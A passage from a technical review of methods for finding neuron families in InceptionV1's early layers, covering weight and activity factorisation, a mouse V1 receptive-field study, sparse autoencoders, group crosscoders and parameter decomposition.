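$$r_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\sum_k k\,\lambda_k}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Ten equally strong eigenvectors give an effective rank of 5.5, so the effective rank is not a count of components. It increased with depth, and training sets with more classes or more varied images led to more relevant eigenvectors.

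Their similarity measure for two covariances $C_1$ and $C_2$ starts from

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\lVert C_1^{1/2}C_2^{1/2}\rVert_1}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}C_1\;\operatorname{tr}C_2}}$$

where the numerator adds up the singular values of the product. They rescaled this so that 0 is the similarity to a randomly rotated copy and 1 is the similarity to a fresh sample from the same distribution. Two networks trained on ImageNet from different starting weights were highly similar. So were networks trained on different datasets, including two sets of ImageNet classes with none in common, though the similarity faded in the later layers.

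Two networks trained on different random labels resembled each other up to the fifth layer, but their similarity to networks trained on true labels was only about 0.2. All these networks had identical spatial filters by design, so sharing spatial filters does not make networks learn the same mixtures.

In the plots comparing individual eigenvectors, a match counts as significant if its cosine reaches five times the level expected by chance, which is $1/\sqrt d$ for $d$ dimensions. With 640 dimensions, this threshold is only about 0.2. The matches are real, but even significantly matched eigenvectors can be only loosely aligned. All of these channel comparisons used small images and a single type of architecture.

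Even a close match between low-rank layers would not show that their families are interpretable. If every neuron in a layer were a random combination of the same five mixtures, the layer would have rank five at most, but it might contain no group of neurons that detect one feature at several angles. The five mixtures are also not unique, and Guth and Ménard do not try to interpret their eigenvectors individually.

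A layer can also have high rank while its families are simple. If twenty families each had two mixtures, and all 40 mixtures were different, the layer would have rank 40. So low rank in the layer is neither necessary nor sufficient for the result in InceptionV1.

Their alignment method could still strengthen the 2021 evidence. A researcher could align the input layers of InceptionV1 and ResNetV2-50, use that alignment to map InceptionV1's HF-factor into ResNetV2-50, and measure the angle between it and ResNetV2-50's own HF-factor. The match would then be measured instead of judged by eye. A random mixture mapped the same way would provide the baseline.

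### Two-part receptive fields in mouse V1

Researchers cannot get weights in this form from mice, but they can test mouse neurons with images designed for each one. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) did this for V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals. They showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet for half a second each and recorded thousands of neurons with calcium imaging, in which cells glow more brightly when active. Overnight they trained small convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response. On 100 photographs held back from training, the predictions had a median correlation of 0.71 with the real responses after correction for noise, across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice.

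The team then used the predictive model in place of the neuron. By feature visualisation they found the image with the strongest predicted response. From this best image they derived 20 varied images $I_1,\dots,I_{20}$ by minimising

$$L=\frac{1}{20}\sum_i\max\!\Big(0.85-\frac{r_i}{r_{\text{best}}},\,0\Big)-\lambda\,\min_{i\neq j} d(I_i,I_j)$$

where $r_i$ is the predicted response to image $i$ and $d$ is the distance between two images in pixels. The first term penalises images that fall below 85% of the best response, and the second pushes the two most similar images apart. The differences among the finished images reveal what the neuron ignores. The Circuits researchers used a diversity term for the same purpose on one of their detectors.

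The next day, the team showed the mice the synthetic images and recorded the same neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, less than the predicted 85%. As a control, Ding and colleagues used images that were closer to the best image in pixels but differed from it in random directions. These produced only 55% of the response that the varied images did. The neurons' tolerance therefore depends on the kind of change, not just its size.

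For many neurons the 20 images had two parts. One part of the receptive field (the region of the image that affects the neuron) contained nearly the same pattern every time. The other contained a texture that could shift freely. To test this description, the team built new images from a fixed pattern and random crops of one texture, and then removed or exchanged the parts. All the responses in this table come from real neurons:

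| Images shown | Response | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| fixed pattern plus texture crops | 86% | varied images |
| texture crops over the whole field | 31% | varied images |
| best image without the fixed part | 74% | best image |
| best image without the texture part | 33% | best image |
| fixed part replaced by random photograph patches | 55% | fixed pattern plus texture crops |
| texture replaced by other neurons' textures | 74% | fixed pattern plus texture crops |

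Both parts contribute, but losing the texture matters much more. The masks did not fully hide the part they were meant to remove, so the figures may understate the importance of each part. Putting the wrong content in the fixed part reduced the response more than leaving it empty, which would make sense if some patterns suppress the neuron. No one has published comparable figures for the high-low frequency detectors, although the experiment would be easier in a network than in a mouse.

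These neurons do not form a separate class with a sharp border. The team measured how well a neuron's predicted response holds up as texture fills more of its field. The median score was 0.53 for simulated simple cells, which respond only to an edge at an exact position, and 0.87 for simulated complex cells, which respond to an edge at any nearby position. The real neurons lay between them, with a median of 0.65.

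### Spatial frequency and object boundaries in the mouse

The closest link to high-low frequency detectors is a difference in spatial frequency between the texture part and the fixed part. The texture part preferred higher frequencies in about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, and the fixed part did in 5%. "High" is relative to a mouse's eyesight. In the tests with striped patterns described below, the fine patterns had one cycle every 6 to 16 degrees of the visual field, and the coarse ones had one every 16 to 58 degrees.

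To find out whether this helps to detect objects, Ding and colleagues searched more than a million crops from photographs of birds whose outlines people had marked. For each neuron, they compared 100 random crops with the 100 predicted to activate it most strongly. The division between the two parts of the receptive field followed the bird's outline better in the strongly activating crops for 51% of neurons, and worse for 5%.

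They then filled the birds and their backgrounds with striped patterns while keeping the outlines. This removed other cues, such as the colour or shape of feathers. For 99% of the neurons, the crop with the strongest predicted response contained a boundary. The two sides differed only in frequency for 39% of neurons, only in orientation for 22%, and in both for 38%. Most simulated simple and complex cells instead preferred a single uniform pattern. The texture part tended to line up with the side with finer stripes, whether that was the bird or the background.

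These boundary tests used the predictive model, not live neurons. *How mice see* (2026), a press release from the University of Göttingen, quotes one of the researchers saying that experiments in real mouse brains confirmed the predicted properties. That is true of the synthetic images and the two-part structure, but the boundary results still depend on how well the model generalises to striped birds. In ordinary photographs, the median correlation between frequency and predicted response was only 0.09 for the texture part and −0.14 for the fixed part, so frequency explains little of how a typical neuron's response varies between photographs.

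### How close the mouse neurons are to the artificial detectors

Ding and colleagues say that the two-part structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors and suggest that brains and artificial networks may share this way of finding boundaries. The resemblance is only partial. In the account of InceptionV1, both sides of a detector respond to a general kind of texture. In the mouse, only the finer side does, while the coarser side needs a particular pattern in a particular place. The team tested an alternative in which both parts contained freely shifting textures. The resulting images were less like the original ones and less effective, which is evidence that the mouse neurons don't simply follow the InceptionV1 design.

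Some of this difference may come from the frequencies themselves. Shifting a fine texture slightly leaves much the same mixture of light and dark within a small area, but shifting a coarse pattern by the same distance can replace a dark region with a light one. Applying the mouse method to the fifteen detectors in mixed3a would show whether their coarse side is as selective. A model with built-in rotation, like the one Ecker and colleagues used for V1 in 2018, could test whether the mouse neurons form a family that covers all angles.

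Responses alone can't show whether the mouse neurons are built from two shared components, but the study also includes some data on connections from MICrONS, a project that recorded neurons in one mouse and then reconstructed their wiring with an electron microscope. The team identified 706 connected pairs between 19 sending neurons and 570 receiving ones. Receiving neurons tolerated more variation than the neurons that sent them signals, by 0.16 on the team's diversity scale, compared with 0.14 for pairs that ran close together without connecting. The effect is small and is based on few sending neurons.

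This analysis counts synapses and does not factorise their weights. All the neurons in it are excitatory, whereas the spatial factors in InceptionV1 rely on inhibition as much as excitation. An equivalent of the 2021 factorisation would need a table of many two-part neurons and their inputs, including the strength and sign of each connection and the part of the visual field each input covers. Researchers could then test whether neurons with different preferred directions draw on the same groups of fine and coarse inputs. Ding and colleagues expect that more complete wiring data from MICrONS will allow tests of how several inputs jointly produce a two-part receptive field.

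## What other decompositions find in the same layers

The Circuits researchers chose each family by hand before factorising its weights, so they could not use the factorisation to check their choice. Other methods start from the neurons' responses to photographs, or from the weights' effect on the network's output, and do not require choosing a family first. In InceptionV1's early layers, results from these methods mostly support the hand-chosen families, but they also show that the best-studied family was incomplete.

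### Factorising activity instead of weights

Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, applied NMF to the activity of trained image classifiers, as far as they knew for the first time. Their matrix $X$ has a row for every position in every image and a column for every channel:

$$X \approx HF, \qquad H \ge 0,\; F \ge 0$$

Each row of $F$ is a mixture of channels, and the matching column of $H$ gives that mixture's strength at every position, forming a heat map for each image. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they don't need to be split into positive and negative parts. Collins and colleagues preferred NMF to PCA because positive and negative entries in PCA's factors cancel, which makes a single factor hard to interpret.

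The factors came from the last convolutional layer of VGG-19. On photographs of a gymnast, a single factor covered most of her body. Two factors separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated arms from legs, and a fourth picked out the beam. Comparison with hand-labelled object parts confirmed many such matches between factors and parts, even for sets of only a few images. Because this is a late layer, the result is not direct evidence about families of early neurons.

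Channels with similar weights to later neurons can share a weight factor even if they are rarely active in the same places, whereas an activity factor groups channels that are active together. If separate conv2d2 neurons respond to fur and to small print, they could share the HF-factor, but NMF on activity would probably separate them, because photographs rarely contain both in the same spot. Running NMF on conv2d2 activity would therefore be another test of whether the HF-factor combines several kinds of fine texture.

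*Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks* (Saini and Papalexakis, 2020) factorised the pixels of a set of images together with the activity of several layers of a ResNet-18. One shared matrix contains how strongly each image belongs to each factor, so every factor has typical images, a set of neurons and an average pattern of pixels. Factors shared more neurons in the earlier layers than in the later ones, as expected if early detectors serve many purposes. The method is poorly suited to finding families because it flattens each layer's activity, so one channel counts as a different neuron at every position.

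### PCA and ICA in the first two layers

In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) looked for the properties that vary within a layer's families. They define a tuning dimension as a property of the stimulus, such as angle, that accounts for much of the variation in a group's activity. They ran InceptionV1 on a million ImageNet photographs and recorded a layer's activity at one random position in each. They compared several ways of reducing these data to a few components, including PCA and independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for components that vary as independently of one another as possible, and unlike PCA it does not require them to be at right angles.

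To interpret a component, the team sampled 32 points along it, converted each point back into a pattern of activity, and optimised an image to reproduce that pattern. If one property changed steadily from the first image to the last, they counted it as a tuning dimension.

They first tried this on an artificial layer of 28 Gabor filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase (which side of an edge is dark). ICA recovered all three properties and PCA missed angle. NMF and a fourth method, locally linear embedding, recovered none. The team then applied PCA and ICA to the real layers, with 16 components each:

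| Expected dimension | conv2d0, PCA | conv2d0, ICA | conv2d1, PCA | conv2d1, ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor frequency | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gabor angle | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gabor phase | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| green/purple contrast | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| orange/blue contrast | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| green/red contrast | no | yes | no | yes |
| blue/red contrast | yes | yes | yes | yes |

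Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA missed some dimensions because its components must be at right angles.

NMF's failure on the artificial layer is more surprising, since NMF works well on the weights of high-low frequency detectors. Dey and colleagues suspect the rule against negative values, but their way of making images could also explain it. The optimisation compares patterns by cosine similarity, which ignores their overall size. If the other components stay at zero, a point on an NMF component is the mixture $\mathbf f$ multiplied by some amount $t$, and

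$$\cos(t\,\mathbf f,\,\mathbf x)=\cos(\mathbf f,\,\mathbf x)\qquad\text{for every } t>0$$

Every point along an NMF component therefore corresponds to the same image. With PCA and ICA, the average activity is added back, so the pattern changes along the component. NMF may have found sensible mixtures that this test could not reveal.

The results support the 2020 catalogue only weakly, because the seven expected dimensions came from the catalogue and the researchers judged the images by eye, knowing what they hoped to find. They warn of confirmation bias themselves. Their method also finds properties that vary, but doesn't show which neurons belong together.

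Angle may be harder to recover in later families. The artificial filters covered only 90 degrees, so a single component could span the range. A family that covers the full circle needs at least two components, such as a cosine and a sine, because a circle returns to its starting point and a straight line does not. Dey and colleagues stopped at conv2d1 because later layers have many more neurons and no obvious list of dimensions to expect.

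### Curve detectors missing from the catalogue

PCA cannot return more components than a layer has neurons, but a layer may represent more features than that. It can give each feature its own combination of neurons, as long as only a few features are present at once. Researchers call this superposition, and it is a common explanation for polysemantic neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features by learning to rebuild a layer's activity $\mathbf x$ from a long list of directions $\mathbf d_i$:

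$$\mathbf x \approx \mathbf b + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf x)\,\mathbf d_i, \qquad f_i(\mathbf x)\ge 0$$

Training penalises both the error and the total of the $f_i$, so that only a few features are active for any input.

For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. In mixed3b, some features closely matched known curve-detecting neurons, and others responded to curves at angles that no single neuron covered. Gorton tested the features with drawn curves like those the Circuits researchers used, so this evidence does not depend on judging feature visualisations.

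Other features came from neurons that had been hard to classify. Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. When Gorton increased the penalty on feature activity, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This suggests that the double-curve feature was an artefact of a penalty that was too weak, but it also shows that the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

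Neuron 376 in mixed3b is one of the boundary detectors that give similar weights to both polarities of high-low frequency detectors. The autoencoder appears to split it into a general boundary detector and one that responds specifically to fur, both at the same angle. These similar weights may therefore account for only one of the neuron's two functions, and its preference for fur on one side may come from other inputs.

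These examples come from what Gorton calls a very early report, not a systematic survey. The autoencoders for the two mixed layers also covered only one branch each, the 3×3 branch in mixed3a and the 5×5 branch in mixed3b. When Gorton later trained one on all of mixed3b, many features were spread across branches. Even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, so covering only one branch probably affects them less than other families. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work and reports examples of superposition across layers.

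### What an incomplete family does to the factors

If some members of a family exist only as combinations of neurons, a factorisation of the obvious neurons leaves them out. To include such a feature, one can add up the incoming weights of its neurons. Let $e_o$ be the amount that the feature reads from neuron $o$. Ignoring the ReLU, its weights are

$$W_{\text{feature}}[i,j,c]=\sum_o e_o\,W[i,j,c,o]$$

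If the feature reads only from neurons in the family, this sum contains no new mixtures of inputs. For instance, a feature that reads equally from a left–right and an up–down high-low frequency detector would have a diagonal spatial map but the same HF-factor and LF-factor. If the feature also reads from neurons outside the family, it may bring in other inputs. Fitting only its spatial map, as in the test with a held-out neuron, would show whether it does.

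Missing members should matter little for a family with rotation-invariant inputs, but they matter more for curve detectors, because a factorisation that omits some angles could also miss the mixtures that only those angles use.

Nobody appears to have looked for missing high-low frequency detectors. Gorton's mixed3a autoencoder would be a good place to start, since the detectors discussed by number in the 2021 article are probably all in the 3×3 branch. The detectors' inputs could be tested by comparing the HF-factor with the features of the conv2d2 autoencoder. If one feature points in nearly the same direction as the HF-factor, conv2d2 probably represents fine texture as a single feature. If rebuilding the HF-factor takes several features, the detectors combine features that conv2d2 represents separately.

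### Searching for families by their symmetry

A sparse autoencoder lists features without sorting them into families. The group crosscoder that Gorton trained on mixed3b sorts them by how they change when the image turns. It uses 32 versions of each image, namely 16 rotations of the original and 16 of its mirror image. The crosscoder receives the layer's activity for the original only, and has to predict the activity for all 32 versions. Each feature $\mathbf d_i$ therefore consists of 32 blocks, one for each version, and rotating a feature means changing the order of its blocks. The similarity of two features is the best match over all rotations and reflections $g$:

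$$S_{ij}=\max_g\,\cos(\mathbf d_i,\; g\cdot \mathbf d_j)$$

Two curve detectors at different angles get a high score because a suitable rotation nearly turns one into the other. This criterion is close to the definition of an equivariant family, and using it doesn't require deciding in advance what the members detect. A plain autoencoder trained on the same layer also showed structure among the curve detectors, but it separated the families much less clearly.

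Comparing the blocks within one feature shows that feature's own symmetry. A curve matches itself only after a full turn, but a line also matches itself after half a turn. High-low frequency detectors should behave like curves, and boundary detectors that ignore polarity should behave like lines. Researchers could already use Gorton's mixed3b features to check the boundary detectors, but the high-low frequency detectors are in mixed3a, which would need its own crosscoder. That crosscoder could also suggest unnoticed families to factorise.

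### Splitting weights by their effect on behaviour

Parameter decomposition again works on the weights, but it evaluates a component by how the network's output changes when the component is removed. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits all of a network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights. As few components as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it has low rank and involves few layers.

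For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much every component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and adjusts them until the output matches the original network's. The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models. But every component is as large as the whole network, and the researcher has to choose how many to keep for each input.

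Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper by splitting each weight matrix separately into products of one column and one row. There can be more of these subcomponents than the rank of the matrix. A small trained function predicts how important each one is for a given input, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

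$$m=g+(1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with $g=1$ stays intact, while one with $g=0$ may shrink by any amount. Training keeps the output the same under these random reductions and pushes $g$ towards zero. A subcomponent therefore counts as unimportant only if the network can do without any part of it. The tests again used toy models.

This approach could settle a question about high-low frequency detectors that factorising expanded weights cannot. Let $F$ and $C$ be the amounts of fine and coarse texture at one position, and consider two possible bottlenecks with two channels each:

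$$U_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad U_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are the bottleneck channels and the columns are $F$ and $C$. With $U_1$, the channels pass on fine and coarse texture separately. With $U_2$, they compute "fine minus coarse" and "coarse minus fine". If a detector adds the first channel and subtracts the second after the bottleneck's ReLU, it receives $F-C$ in both cases. The expanded weights are (1, −1) for $U_1$ and (2, −2) for $U_2$, so every factorisation of these weights gives the same result for both, apart from scale.

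Parameter decomposition should distinguish $U_1$ from $U_2$. $U_1$ has rank 2, and the network doesn't need the subcomponent that carries coarse texture where there is only fine texture. $U_2$ has rank 1, so one subcomponent is enough, and the network needs it wherever the amounts of fine and coarse texture differ. Applying the method to the real bottleneck could therefore show whether the HF-factor and LF-factor are separate in the running network or two halves of one signed mixture. In a convolutional layer, the method would need to predict importance separately for each position, because an image can have fine texture in one place and coarse texture in another.

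### A convolutional test and the follow-ups of 2026

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) tried a related method on a convolutional vision network in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. They decompose gradients instead of weights. They compare the network's output for one input with its output for another, chosen at random, and compute how changing each weight would alter the difference. The method then learns a set of directions in weight space, a few of which should be enough to rebuild the gradient for any pair of inputs.

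After tests on toy models, Chrisman and colleagues applied the method to a middle block of MobileNetV3-small with 100 directions. The reconstruction error was 23%, and about 40% of the directions were never used. Some directions related to animal faces, colours or backgrounds, judging by the images they affected most, but many were hard to interpret. This quick demonstration, with little tuning, showed that the method can run on a vision network, but it did not examine orientation families or shared mixtures of inputs.

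The main follow-ups have moved to language models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the stochastic method to small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They replaced random reductions with ones chosen to do as much damage as possible, a stricter test of whether a subcomponent is unimportant.

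The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the method used roughly 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents whether it started with half or four times the usual number. With NMF, by contrast, the researcher sets the number of components. The survey also reports, as a weakness, that a longer search (320 steps) found ways of reducing supposedly unimportant subcomponents that changed the output drastically.

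Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie each weight component to a feature of the activity and train it to reproduce the output of its own matrix rather than that of the whole network. They tested single matrices in models as large as Qwen-3-8B. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model judge picked the odd example out of five 62% of the time for their components, but did no better than chance (20%) for components they trained with Bushnaq and colleagues' method. Because the method matches only a single matrix's output, testing it on one layer of InceptionV1 would take fairly little compute.

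In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey look only for the components that process chosen inputs and group everything else into one large component. This method might suit the study of a single neuron family, using photographs of texture boundaries as the chosen inputs. Their published tests used toy models and language models, and nobody appears to have applied any form of parameter decomposition to InceptionV1.

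| Method | Input | Main constraint | Output | Validation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided NMF on weights | weights of a chosen family | non-negative channel factors | shared mixtures and their placement | feature visualisations and tuning curves |
| NMF on activity | activity at all positions in a set of images | no negative values | mixtures with heat maps | hand-labelled object parts |
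| PCA and ICA | activity at random positions | right angles (PCA) or independence (ICA) | tuning dimensions | artificial filters; catalogue, by eye |
| Sparse autoencoder | activity at sampled positions | few active features | more features than neurons | photographs and drawn curves |
| Group crosscoder | activity for 32 versions of each image | few active features that predict all versions | features sorted by symmetry | comparison with the catalogue |
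| Attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition | weights and network outputs | sum to the weights; few needed per input | weight components | toy models with known mechanisms |
| Local loss landscape decomposition | gradients for pairs of inputs | few directions per pair | directions in the space of weights | toy models; most affected images, by eye |
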